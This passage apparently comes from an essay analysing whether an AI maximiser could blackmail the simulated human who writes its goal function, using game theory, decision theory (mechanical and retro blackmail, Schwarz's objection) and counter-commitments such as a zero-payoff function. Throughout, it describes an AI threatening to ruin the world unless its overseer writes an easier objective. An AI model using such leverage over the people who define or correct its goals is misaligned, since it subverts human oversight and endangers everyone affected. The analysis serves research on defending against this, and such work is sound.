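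The gain of 0.2 also depends on how H scales the function. H could write a more generous version of V that divides every score by 0.8 and caps the result at 1. M would then get the maximum by serving V and would have nothing to gain from a threat. But H would have to know in advance how well M can do. If H set the standard too low, M might stop short of its best, and if H set it too high, M could still gain something from a threat. Chance can also leave M with something to gain. Suppose M's best policy leads to scores of 1 and 0.6 with equal probability, so that the average is still 0.8. The generous function returns 1 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, for an average of 0.875, and M could still gain 0.125 if H wrote E.

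### Two equilibria

M's choice depends on how likely H is to yield, which depends on H's policy. Suppose H can choose between two policies. A *refuser* writes V whether or not M threatens. A *yielder* writes E if M threatens and V otherwise.

| | H is a refuser | H is a yielder |
|---|---|---|
| M makes no threat | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| M threatens | 0, 0 | 1, 0.3 |

A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. If neither side randomises, this game has two equilibria. In one, M makes no threat and H is a refuser. M's payoff would drop from 0.8 to 0 if M threatened, and H would gain nothing by becoming a yielder. In the other, M threatens and H is a yielder. M's payoff would drop from 1 to 0.8 if M withdrew the threat, and H's would drop from 0.3 to 0 if H refused.

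M does better in the equilibrium with the threat, H does better in the one without it, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which will occur. If we hold M's policy fixed, a refuser and a yielder do equally well when M makes no threat, and the yielder does better when M makes one. Some game theorists discard policies that are weakly dominated in this way, and they would predict the threat.

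Refusal helps H only if M considers H's policy before choosing its own. M then serves V if H's policy is to refuse, and H gets 0.8 instead of 0.3. So the outcome depends on which side adapts to the other, as it did for the baron and the countess. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even for two agents that can simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and make no threat, but the victim might equally well foresee the threatener's firm commitment and give in.

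### Carrying out a threat that has failed

If H refuses, V becomes M's goal, and M's policy is to reduce V to 0 when it could have 0.8. M would be damaging the only thing it values to punish H, who has finished deliberating and will never know.

Human blackmailers often have a further reason to carry out a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that doing so makes others fear them and their future threats more credible. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong also argues that much of extortion's power comes from the outside audience. A gang that collects protection money from twenty shops can wreck one to frighten the other nineteen. M has only one H, and nothing M does to the world can influence H afterwards. M might want a reputation with other agents in the real world, but the argument about H doesn't rely on this.

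M would therefore carry out the threat only if it had bound itself beforehand or were updateless. Suppose an updateless M put *y* at 0.9 before it learned H's verdict. The threat was then worth 0.9, compared with 0.8 for serving V. By choosing the threat, M accepted a one-in-ten chance of ruining the world, and it goes ahead when that case arises. A causal M would relent, and H could foresee this.

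The commitment also has to be conditional. If M committed to harming V whatever H wrote, H would get 0 either way and have no reason to yield. The 2025 paper *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* points out that existing schemes for conditional commitment require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. M can reveal neither to H, so H has to work out unaided what M would do, including if H refused to yield.

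### What an offer could add

M might try to get E from H with a promise instead of a threat. A pure offer would leave M's conduct after V unchanged and add some reward.

M cannot offer a reward for writing V, because it already does its best for V when V is its goal. It can only offer a reward for writing E. After E, M gets 1 whatever it does, so it can promise to serve V without lowering its own payoff. Under the policy "serve after V, serve after E", H gets 0.8 either way and so neither gains nor loses by writing E.

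Even a slight doubt about the promise would then lead H to write V. After V, M serves the world because it has no other way to get a high payoff. After E, M is indifferent, so it could keep any promise without lowering its payoff but has no motive to. If H sees a 5% chance that M will neglect V after E, writing E is worth 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.775 to H, less than the 0.8 H can get by writing V.

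An offer could attract H if V omitted something H wanted. For example, H might think it improper to include a private wish in a function meant to guide the whole world, and M could promise to grant that wish after E. But H decides what goes into V, so such an offer can work only for wishes that H cannot or will not write into it.

H might also fear having specified V wrongly. Suppose H sees a 20% chance of a mistake that would lead M, serving V as written, to bring the world to only 0.3 by H's real standards, rather than 0.8. Writing V is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. If M promised to act after E on its own understanding of what H wanted, and H expected this to yield 0.8, the offer would be worth 0.1 to H. To accept, H would have to trust M's understanding of H's values more than a statement H had spent centuries preparing, even though M would have nothing at stake in getting those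 values right.

M can also combine a promise with a threat. Under the policy "harm after V, serve after E", M's threshold stays at 0.8, but H now gets 0.8 instead of 0.3 by yielding, which gives it a much stronger reason to yield. Under the milder policy "neglect after V, serve after E", H gets 0.8 by yielding and 0.3 by refusing, and M's threshold falls to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. An M that compares policies in advance would probably include the promise, since it loses nothing by rewarding H and up to 0.8 by punishing H.

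If H trusted the promise completely, yielding to either combined policy would leave H no worse off by its own standards, since the world would reach the same 0.8 as before. But the world's future would then depend on M keeping its word, and M would no longer want the world to go well.

### Blackmail or hard bargaining

H might adopt the rule that Yudkowsky suggested for the countess and respond to offers but not to threats. To follow it, H has to tell the two apart, which is difficult. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade. Once a threat has been made, both sides do better if the victim gives in than if the threatener carries it out, just as a buyer and a seller both do better if they agree on a price.

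A dealer has a rare stamp that is worth £100 to her and £1,000 to a collector. She vows to refuse anything below £900. If he offers £500 and she keeps her vow, they both lose. She made the vow only to get more money out of him, and he would prefer her to be unable to make it. The same is true of the baron's threat, but most people would call the dealer's vow hard bargaining rather than blackmail.

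In his later post *extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong tries to separate the two by comparing each outcome with a *default*, what happens if nobody makes a threat. In extortion, the victim's surrender is the best outcome for the threatener and leaves the victim worse off than the default. Carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener, and the victim would also be worse off than the default. This last condition distinguishes extortion from a trade negotiation. If the collector refuses the dealer's price, he goes home without the stamp, as he would have done if they had never met, whereas the countess who refuses to pay faces a scandal she would otherwise have avoided.

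M's threat meets all of these conditions if the default is that M serves V. With other defaults, the same threat looks different.

| Default | H's score in the default | Change if H yields (0.3) | Change if H refuses (0) | M's policy looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M serves V | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 | extortion |
| M does nothing for the world | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | a threat that H can escape without loss |
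| M harms V | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | an offer |

Bargaining theory has an idea related to starting from harm, the *threat point* that John Nash proposed in 1953. It is the outcome if talks fail, assuming each side has chosen its fallback action to improve its bargaining position. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies compromise between agents who do not actually bargain with each other, shows that bargains based on this point can be worse than a Nash equilibrium. It leaves the choice of starting point as an open problem.

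The middle row matters more in practice, because a reasonable person might choose it. The policy "neglect after V, serve after E" is a generous offer compared with a world that has no maximiser, since it raises H's score from 0.3 to 0.8. But it is a refusal to work until H changes the terms if the comparison is with an M that does what its designers intended.

Armstrong gives several human disputes of this kind. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. He also describes a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. This is plainly blackmail if he followed them for that purpose, but less clearly so if they happened to walk into a picture of someone else and he charges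 a fee to suppress it.

A promised gift can be coercive, so H cannot settle the matter by asking whether M promises a benefit or a harm. In an example from *Game Manipulators* (2023), a paper on binding contracts, two players, Row and Column, would each receive €10 if left alone. An outsider tells Row that unless Row pays a €3 fee, the outsider will give Row €2 whenever Row plays a certain move. The gift would make that move Row's best one. Column would foresee this and change its own move, leaving Row with only €6, including the gift. Row therefore pays the fee and keeps €7.

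Legal scholars have a similar problem, since it can be illegal to demand money for not doing something legal. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes that a threat is *contrived*, and so coercive, if the threatened act would not have happened had it been impossible to make a threat. A photographer who would otherwise have sold the pictures to a newspaper is therefore giving the couple a warning, while one who would have thrown them away is making a contrived threat.

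The test is fairly clear in M's case. If M could not influence H, it would serve V after V, as in the fixed-output calculation. A policy of harming or neglecting V after V is therefore contrived, even if M combines it with a promise. Neglect after E is not contrived, because an M with E as its goal has no motive to help the world in any case. H can treat that prospect as a warning and weigh it like any other fact about M.

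*Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions a similar default, which is what an agent would have done if it were just maximising its own utility. This is ambiguous for M, because in the policy-dependent calculation M makes the threat in order to maximise its utility. Elhauge's test avoids the ambiguity by assuming that threats are impossible, but H would still have to know M well enough to say what M would do in that case.

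One commenter under *An argument against indirect normativity* doubted that blackmail is distinct from bargaining. On this view, "blackmail" is mostly a word for how it feels to be offered a very unfair bargain, and the remedy is to learn to bargain well and avoid strong opponents until then. H has centuries to learn but cannot choose a weaker opponent, because anything H writes is an instruction to M.

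## Whether the simulated person should refuse

Once M has made its threat, refusing looks like a mistake, because it leaves the world at 0 while yielding would leave it at 0.3. The argument for refusing is that M has no reason to threaten an H that it knows will refuse.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument with a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that, once started, will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program herself. Since publication would hurt her too, she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she predicts perfectly. The victim has received her blackmail letter and must decide whether to pay.

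Causal and evidential agents pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer predicts this and so targets them. Either agent would have paid beforehand for a way to bind itself to refuse. A functional agent doesn't need one. It considers what would follow from each possible output of its decision procedure when it holds the letter. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer predicted payment and sent the letter, and the agent loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", the blackmailer predicted refusal and never started the program. The functional agent would therefore refuse if it received a letter, so the blackmailer doesn't send it one.

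Her refusal depends on the numbers. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. Above an error rate of 0.1% she pays. (The paper's own example of a rate at which she pays is 0.011%, apparently a slip for 0.11%.)

H can make the same comparison. Let *a* be the probability that M threatens H even though H is a refuser, through misjudgment or for any other reason. A refuser expects 0.8 × (1 − *a*), while a yielder, whom M always threatens, gets 0.3. Refusing is better if *a* is below 0.625. H can tolerate far more error than the victim of mechanical blackmail because H would lose 0.5 of a possible 0.8 by yielding, whereas the victim can avoid the damage by paying a thousandth of it.

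The case for refusal is much weaker if M adds a promise to the threat. Under "harm after V, serve after E", H gets 0.8 by yielding if M keeps its promise. If H thinks there is a 5% chance that M would neglect the world instead, yielding is worth 0.775, and refusing is better only if *a* is below about 3%. An H that trusted the promise completely would gain nothing by refusing.

### When the threatener has the original code

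H is in one respect worse off than the victim of mechanical blackmail, who could have committed to refusing before the blackmailer made her prediction. M works from the goal definition, which fixes H's starting point, and nothing H decides later can cause that definition to change. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a similar problem called retro blackmail. A researcher has stolen the original source code of a wealthy AI system that trades on the stock market. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the system will pay. After the theft but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the system has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

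The system should take the chance to make itself unable to pay, since the researcher could then deduce from its original code that it would. But a causal agent declines. It reasons that the researcher is studying a copy, whose behaviour its own choice can't affect. If the copy would pay, the researcher will release the virus anyway, so the agent wants to remain able to pay. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even give up $49 million to keep that ability.

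A causal agent that chooses its whole policy in advance refuses ordinary blackmail but still gives in to retro blackmail. To refuse that too, it must also recognise that it and the copy follow the same procedure and will therefore reach the same conclusion.

To refuse, H must care about M's conduct and also see M's policy as depending on H's own. An H that takes M's policy as given will yield, even if it cares about M's conduct.

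### Schwarz's objection

Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that none of this helps someone who already faces a blackmailer. In his example, paying $1 averts ruin, and the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so an agent following functional decision theory could end up in this position. The victim is also certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing cannot deter anyone.

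One commenter under his post replied that a functional agent *will* pay if the demand is small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. If ruin costs $1,000,000, the agent pays $1 if the blackmailer errs more than once in a million predictions. Schwarz accepted that the answer depends on the error rate, but pointed out that a blackmailer could be reliable enough for the theory to recommend refusing. *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* defends refusal when the blackmailer errs once in a googol (10^100) predictions. On this defence, the victim's decision is first made in the blackmailer's head, so being disposed to pay means an almost certain loss of $1, which is worse than the one-in-a-googol chance of losing $1,000,000 that comes with being disposed to refuse.

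*On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, another reply, posted on LessWrong, attributes the objection to the unstated assumption that once people are in a situation, how they got there no longer matters. It also argues that the victim cannot assume she is real. She might be the version of herself that the blackmailer imagines while making the prediction, and which of the two she is depends on whether she pays. When a reader quoted the reply in Schwarz's comment section, Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical.

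H could not give that answer. It exists only as part of a definition, and M learns about it by reasoning about that definition. H also receives no letter and discovers a threat only by working out M's policy. If M is responsive, that policy depends on what H would do after discovering the threat. Schwarz's objection is therefore weaker against H than against a human victim. It becomes strong again if H concludes that M will carry out the threat whatever policy H adopts, because refusing would then ruin the world for nothing.

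The two sides also measure success differently. Schwarz compares only agents who face the same choice, while Yudkowsky and Soares also count the cases where an agent is never blackmailed because it would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for their theory only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour and not on the procedure that produces it, and they admit that they cannot yet define fairness formally. H's problem seems fair in this sense, since M responds to what H writes or would write.

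Schwarz grants that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its whole lifetime should consider how often others will threaten it. The designers of a goal definition are in a similar position because they choose whom to simulate. They could agree with Schwarz about what is rational for a victim and still prefer an H that refuses. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the wider debate as an impasse between deeply held intuitions, and proposes to resolve it by treating this style of decision theory as a theory of commitment.

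### The missing no-blackmail equilibrium

In the 2013 discussion of Christiano's proposal, Yudkowsky made a less confident claim than the one he and Soares published later. He wrote that blackmail could let a remote attacker take control of an AI with a *logical decision theory* (the family that includes functional and updateless theories) unless the AI had a "no-blackmail equilibrium", which nobody yet knew how to describe. He considered this one of many small problems that could each be fatal, and said workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked, were trying to solve it.

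The simple game between M and H has one equilibrium without a threat and another in which M threatens and H yields. A full solution would have to explain why capable agents should reach the first rather than the second, and define blackmail for games in general.

No generally accepted solution seems to have appeared since. Mechanical blackmail doesn't provide one, because it assumes that the blackmailer follows a fixed rule of predicting the victim and acting on the prediction. A solution would have to show that a threatener would adapt to the victim in this way. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes an organisation run by public source code, so anyone can see that it will never give in to blackmail. Its refusal is supposed to follow from a simple, general way of evaluating decisions, with no special rule about threats. But the organisation is safe only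 from opponents who read the code before they settle on a policy.

Blackmail is also hard to define. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, ask how an opponent who will not settle for less than $80 of a shared $100 differs from a barista who will not hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. An AI that refused everything resembling blackmail might be unable to bribe some of its enemies to join it, even though such bribes could be well worth the money.

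### Yielding just rarely enough

A refuser gets 0 if M threatens anyway. H could reduce this risk by yielding sometimes, but rarely enough that M would not gain by threatening.

The ultimatum game shows how such a rule works. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who thinks $5 each is fair could reject every lower offer. This gives the proposer a reason to offer $5, but it wastes the money whenever the two honestly disagree about what is fair. In Arbital's example, the proposer offers $3, keeping $7, and the responder accepts with a probability of 71%. The proposer can then expect 0.71 × $7 = $4.97, slightly less than the $5 from a fair offer. The responder can expect $2.13, rather than nothing from a flat refusal. The responder should accept worse offers less often, so an offer of $1 should be accepted with a probability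 slightly below 5/9.

The countess could treat the baron in the same way. He gains 10 if she pays and loses 100 if he has to reveal the affair, so if she paid 90% of the time, he would still lose 1 on average. If he threatened her anyway, she would lose 19 on average, compared with 100 if she always refused.

In M's case, H can yield with probability 0.79. The threat then gives M an expected utility of 0.79, less than the 0.8 it gets by serving V. H's expected score depends on whether M takes this into account.

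| H's policy | M responds to H's policy | M threatens regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0.8 | 0 |
| Yield with probability 0.79 | 0.8 | 0.79 × 0.3 ≈ 0.24 |
| Always yield | 0.3 | 0.3 |

On these figures, partial yielding is never worse than refusing. It is better than always yielding unless H is at least 89% sure that M will threaten regardless.

The rule is fragile, however, because H has to know M's payoffs. Suppose the best M can do for the world is really 0.7. Threatening still gives M 0.79, so M now does better by threatening, and H gets 0.24 instead of the 0.7 a refuser would have had. The opposite error does little harm. If M could really reach 0.95, H would only be yielding less often than it safely could. A cautious H would therefore leave a wide margin. If it yielded half the time, it would still expect 0.15 from an M that threatened regardless, and no M able to bring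 the world above 0.5 would gain by threatening harm.

H's probability of yielding also has to depend on the threat. If M only threatens to let the world fall to 0.2, yielding with a probability of 0.79 gives M 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.2 = 0.832, so M gains from the threat again. In the example, a probability of 0.71 is low enough to stop M gaining from any threat that gives H a reason to yield, provided M offers nothing better than neglect after E.

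If M was never responsive to H's policy, yielding some of the time cannot prevent the threat. It only limits the damage, and always yielding would limit it slightly more. H might therefore want to make an exception and always yield to such a maximiser. But M would then have a reason to become unresponsive, or to appear so, which raises the question of whose commitment comes first.

Randomising is also difficult for H because its computation always gives the same result. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a man trying to avoid Death, who can predict every choice except one made by a truly random coin. Numbers that only look random to the man do not help him, and they do not help H if M can work them out in advance. M would then threaten only when H was going to yield, and H's expected score would be 0.79 × 0.3 + 0.21 × 0.8, or about 0.41. That is better than always yielding, but only about half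 of what a refuser gets from a responsive M. Partial yielding therefore works best against an M that understands H's policy but cannot calculate H's verdict.

### Changing what one wants

A policy helps H only if M believes that H will keep to it. The philosopher Alexander Pruss considers this problem in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment* (2015), using stories that closely match those of Soares and Fallenstein. John blackmails Patrick because he predicts that Patrick will pay. Patrick could adopt a policy of refusing, but Patrick would do better to drop it once John's demand arrives, and John can foresee this.

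Pruss imagines an agent who can lower his own utility for any outcome but can never raise it. In this model, making a promise lowers the utility of breaking it and leaves the utility of keeping it unchanged. If promising also raised the utility of keeping the promise, people would have a reason to promise to do things they were going to do anyway, such as eating breakfast.

H could use this power to protect itself. Under M's threat, yielding is worth 0.3 to H and refusing is worth 0. If H lowers the value of yielding to a threat by 0.4, to −0.1, it prefers to refuse. M foresees this and serves V, and H never incurs the penalty because it never yields.

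If M threatened anyway, H would leave its commitment in place. Raising the value of yielding back to 0.3 would help, but H cannot do that. It could make itself yield by lowering the value of refusing below −0.1, but it would then get −0.1 instead of 0. If M also promised to serve V after E, the penalty would have to be larger than 0.8.

This model depends entirely on H being unable to reverse the change. Pruss suggests that an agent might build a robot that hurts him if he gives in. A commenter traces the basic logic to Schelling's work in the 1960s and suggests that guilt and other people's disapproval serve the same purpose in ordinary life. Pruss thinks that failing to keep a commitment is in itself bad for a person, whatever the person feels.

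Schwarz recommends something similar as an alternative to functional decision theory. Someone with enough pride would rather ruin both himself and a blackmailer than submit, so refusing is rational for him even under causal decision theory. But giving H such feelings might be risky, because H also writes V. If H came to value defiance or revenge for its own sake, those values might enter the function that M is supposed to serve. Penalising only the act of writing E under a threat would be safer, since the penalty concerns H's verdict and not how the world should be.

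Miller and colleagues expect advanced AI systems to alter their own utility functions for reasons like this. An AI would be a poor target for blackmail if it publicly changed its utility function so that submitting carried a large loss. They think an AI is likely to make such a change under three conditions: it expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. H meets the first condition if refusal would raise its score from 0.3 to 0.8, and the second because it cares what M does. The third is easier for H to meet because M has H's complete definition, but M would still have to work out how centuries of thought had changed H's motives.

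Miller and colleagues add that an AI would do even better if it only *seemed* to have changed, for example by hiding a program that later restored its old utility function. Other agents know this and will look for evidence that is hard to fake. M has the same reason to be suspicious of H, because an H able to rewrite its own values could also arrange to restore the old ones later. Blackmailers could also use the technique to make their threats credible.

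### Whether a human being could hold out

H starts as a model of a human brain, and people cannot normally rewrite their own values. The goal definition might give H tools to do so, but H would have to decide to use them while it was still an ordinary person.

Centuries of reflection might not lead that person to favour refusal. Schwarz works on decision theory professionally and still thinks it insane to refuse in his example. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call some of their conclusions odd and expect people to resist them. If people who have studied the question for years still disagree, H could reach either view.

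H's concern for others makes refusal harder still. The victim in mechanical blackmail risks her own money, but if H refuses and M carries out the threat, everyone in the real world suffers. The designers need H to care about those people, and the more H cares, the harder it is for H to risk their ruin for the sake of a policy.

H could also spend the first years writing V and then hand the verdict over to a program that delivers V without consulting H again. That would be easiest before H had worked out M's policy, while refusal was still an abstract principle. But if H keeps control until the end, it has centuries to reconsider, and only the final verdict counts. A simulated group might be more likely than one person to keep refusing, since its members could disapprove of anyone who wanted to give in.

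The designers could look for someone who is stubborn or already convinced by the argument for refusal. Retro blackmail suggests that the choice of person is the right place to intervene, because M reasons from the original definition. However, nobody can test whether a person's resolve would last several centuries, and a very stubborn person might refuse offers worth accepting.

With the example's figures, H would not need perfect resolve. M gains by threatening harm only if it is more than 80% sure that H will yield, so it would be enough for M to think there is a one-in-four chance that H will refuse. For the milder threats, that chance would need to be about 30%. Ordinary human inconsistency might therefore protect H much as deliberate partial yielding would. But M's probability reflects its uncertainty about a single computation with a fixed result. A more capable M would be surer of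 that result, and if H was in fact going to give in, M would eventually be confident enough to make the threat.

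## Commitments made in response to commitments

If H refuses a threat, M loses only the reward it hoped for. H can also threaten back. M's whole payoff comes from the function H writes, so H can punish M by writing one that is bad for M.

### The zero function

The *zero function* (Z) returns 0 whatever M does. Suppose M threatens to let the world fall to 0.2 unless H writes E. If H refuses by writing V, M still gets 0.2, so M expects to gain from the threat if it puts the chance of H yielding above 0.75. If H has committed to writing Z whenever it refuses, a refusal leaves M with 0, and the chance has to be above 0.8.

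The difference is small because if M carried out this threat, it would already lose most of what it could have had. Z matters more against mild threats. The last two threats in the table give H a reason to yield only if M also promises to serve V after E.

| World's score if M carries out the threat | Chance of yielding M needs if H would otherwise write V | Chance M needs if H would otherwise write Z |
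|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

In the last row, M threatens to do its job slightly badly. It would lose 0.1 if H refused and gain 0.2 if H yielded, so M risks little by trying the threat against plain refusal. Against Z, M loses the full 0.8 whenever a threat fails, so H could yield to any of these threats up to 79% of the time without making them profitable.

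Carrying out the counter-threat would hurt H too. After V, M hurts itself by harming the world. After Z, M gets 0 whatever it does, so it loses nothing by harming the world and has no reason to serve it. Suppose M has threatened to let the world fall to 0.2 and has no plan for what to do after Z, so it would merely neglect the world. H then gets 0.3 from Z. From V, H gets 0.8 if M relents and 0.2 if it does not. H would therefore rather write V if it thinks the chance that M will relent is greater than one in six. Like M, H has threatened something it would prefer not to do when the time comes, so H also needs a commitment.

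### Functions that pay only for certain conduct

H can avoid part of this loss with a function that still rewards M for relenting. For example, the function might return V's score if that score is at least 0.75, and 0 otherwise. M then gets 0.8 for serving V and nothing for neglect or harm. A threat is again worthwhile only if M is more than 80% sure that H will yield, but if the threat fails, M can still get 0.8 by dropping it. H also doesn't have to find out whether M made a threat, because the function depends only on the state of the world.

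A more generous version returns 1 if the world reaches 0.75. M would then get the maximum without threatening anyone, and E could offer it nothing more. But M would have no reason to improve the world beyond 0.75, so H could lose at most 0.05.

Both versions depend on H knowing what M can achieve. If M could bring the world only to 0.7, it would get 0 however hard it tried, so it would gain from a threat with any chance of success. Luck causes a similar problem. If M's best policy led to scores of 1 and 0.6 with equal probability, the generous version would give M 0.5 on average, and M would gain from a threat if it thought H was more likely than not to yield.

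H could instead make the function depend on M's policy. The description of the real world that H scores includes M, so the function could return 0 if M's program contains a threat and V's score otherwise. But H would have to write down an exact test for threats, and nobody has produced one that works for games in general.

It is not obvious that H's counter-threat differs in kind from M's policy. Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a collection of notes on alignment research, defines a threat as any attempt to change other people's incentives in a way that would make them better off if they had committed not to go along. By this definition, M's policy is a threat if M would back down against an H committed to refusing, but H's counter-threat is also a threat if H would back down against an M committed to pressing on. So the definition identifies the aggressor only once we know which side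 adapts to the other. The default outcome gives a better reason for treating the two differently. M can keep its default 0.8 by making no threat, whereas H can recover its own 0.8 only if M gives way.

### Whether anyone commits first

M can extend its policy to cover the counter-threat by committing to harm the world if H writes anything but E, even if H has committed to writing Z. H can likewise commit to writing Z even if M has made that commitment. If both follow through, H writes Z, M harms the world and both get 0. Each commitment works only if the other side takes it into account before making its own.

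One commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* asked what would stop the countess from having already committed never to respond to blackmail. Another answered, "Who precommits first wins." If the countess commits after the baron has, she only guarantees her own exposure. Her commitment helps if the baron knows about it before he makes his threat. If all commitments are public, a countess who receives a threat can infer that she had made no such commitment.

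A third commenter denied that anyone commits "first". They argued that an agent's source code already fixes what it will do in every situation, including how it will respond to others' commitments, and that the agent cannot change the code it started with. On this view, making a commitment only reveals to the other side something that was always true of the agent. The defender of "first" replied that people do change. Someone still considering a drastic plan may lose their nerve, but five minutes later, once they have resolved to do it, they may go through with it.

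The two were partly talking about different things. A person can follow one procedure at ten o'clock and another at eleven, even though what they do at each time is a settled fact. They also nearly agreed that clock time doesn't matter. The defender of "first" said it would make no difference if a coin that decided his fate had landed a thousand years earlier, because only when he learned of the demand mattered. Another participant thought that an agent can do by choosing rationally anything it could have done by binding itself earlier. Whenever it wishes it had committed itself, it can act as if it had, and a baron who reads this in the countess's code will leave her alone.

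Timing doesn't determine the outcome between M and H, because H's deliberation has no date. M's program fixes M's policy and the goal definition fixes H's, so the remark about source code is correct for both, but it doesn't establish who wins. Two fixed programs can each have an output that depends on the other's, and the result still depends on which of them treats the other's policy as given.

### The superior epistemic vantage

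Yudkowsky calls the baron's position the "superior epistemic vantage". The countess takes the baron's tactic as given, and he chooses it knowing that she will.

Two agents cannot both have this advantage over each other. In *The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong at first attributed this to an endless loop, as if two shops had each resolved to charge a pound less than the other. He later corrected himself, because a loop shows only that certain simple programs fail, and a better program might detect the loop and stop. The actual reason is that each agent would be wrong to think that the other took its tactic as fixed.

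The vantage does not depend on intelligence. The countess may be as clever as the baron and consider as many alternatives as she likes, provided both know that doing so will never affect her choice.

A third party can use the vantage to prevent blackmail. The countess's brother, an archduke, could warn the baron that he will shoot the baron for blackmailing her or revealing the affair. This stops the baron if he treats the archduke's policy as fixed. H has no third party to protect it, so it needs the vantage over M itself to deter M with the zero function, while M needs the vantage over H to make its threat work.

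### Why simulating the other side can be a handicap

Christiano's construction gives H very powerful computers, which might let H run M in full. M is limited to real-world computers and can reason about H only in outline. A puzzle known as *agent simulates predictor* suggests that H's greater computing power puts it in the weaker position.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of it that they credit to Vladimir Slepnev, and *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the rules. A human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise, both receive nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely, but the human cannot simulate the agent.

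The human can exploit this by writing 9. The agent runs its simulation, finds the 9, and its best reply is then to write 1. The human needed to know only that the agent would look at the human's number and choose the best reply. Because the agent sees the human's choice exactly, it no longer treats that choice as something its own policy could influence.

The original puzzle changes Newcomb's problem in the same way, by making the agent more powerful than the predictor. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box contains $1 million. Whatever it finds, it does better by taking both boxes. The predictor can foresee this by general reasoning, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

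The handicap is not inevitable. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents a formal model, also Slepnev's, in which one program has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms, so that in a sense each can predict the other. An updateless agent that chooses by searching for proofs takes one box in one case and both boxes in another. The outcome therefore depends on exactly how each side reasons about the other, and computing power does not decide it.

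If H runs M, discovers the policy "harm after V, neglect after E" and treats it as settled, H writes E. M could have predicted this just from knowing that H would study M before deciding how to reply. H does better to decide how it will answer threats *before* it looks at M, and it must make that decision simple enough for M to work out. A reasoner who knows H only in outline may be able to predict a rule that H adopts early and never revisits, but not one that emerges from centuries of simulating possible maximisers. M would have to guess at the latter, and would threaten if its estimate of the chance that H would give in was above the threshold, even if H was in fact going to refuse.

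### Commitments that refer to each other

Agents that can read each other's programs can avoid a standoff. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) shows this for a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player submits a program that reads the text of the other's program before moving. One such program cooperates if the other text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate. If only one does, it defects against the other player's program.

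Tennenholtz shows more generally that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could secure on their own against hostile opponents. This assumes that each program sees the other's actual text. The example is also brittle, since two programs written to cooperate would both defect if one text had an extra comma.

The result allows too many outcomes when applied to M and H. M can push H down to 0 by harming the world, so H cannot guarantee itself anything above 0. The condition therefore allows the outcome in which H writes V and M serves it, but also the one in which M threatens and H writes E for a score of 0.3. Letting H write the zero function, Z, allows still more outcomes. If H could write only V or E, M could guarantee itself at least 0.8, but when H can also write Z, M cannot guarantee itself anything above 0 either.

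Mihály Bárász and colleagues removed the need for identical texts in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic. If a formal system can prove the statement "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X itself. Let X be "both FairBots cooperate". If X were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make X true. The system can prove this implication, so by the theorem it can prove X. Both programs then find the proof and cooperate, even if their code differs.

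As long as its axioms are sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so it can't be exploited. Bárász and colleagues also constructed PrudentBot, which exploits programs that cooperate with everyone. The original results assume unlimited time to search for proofs, but later work obtained similar results for limited searches that are long enough.

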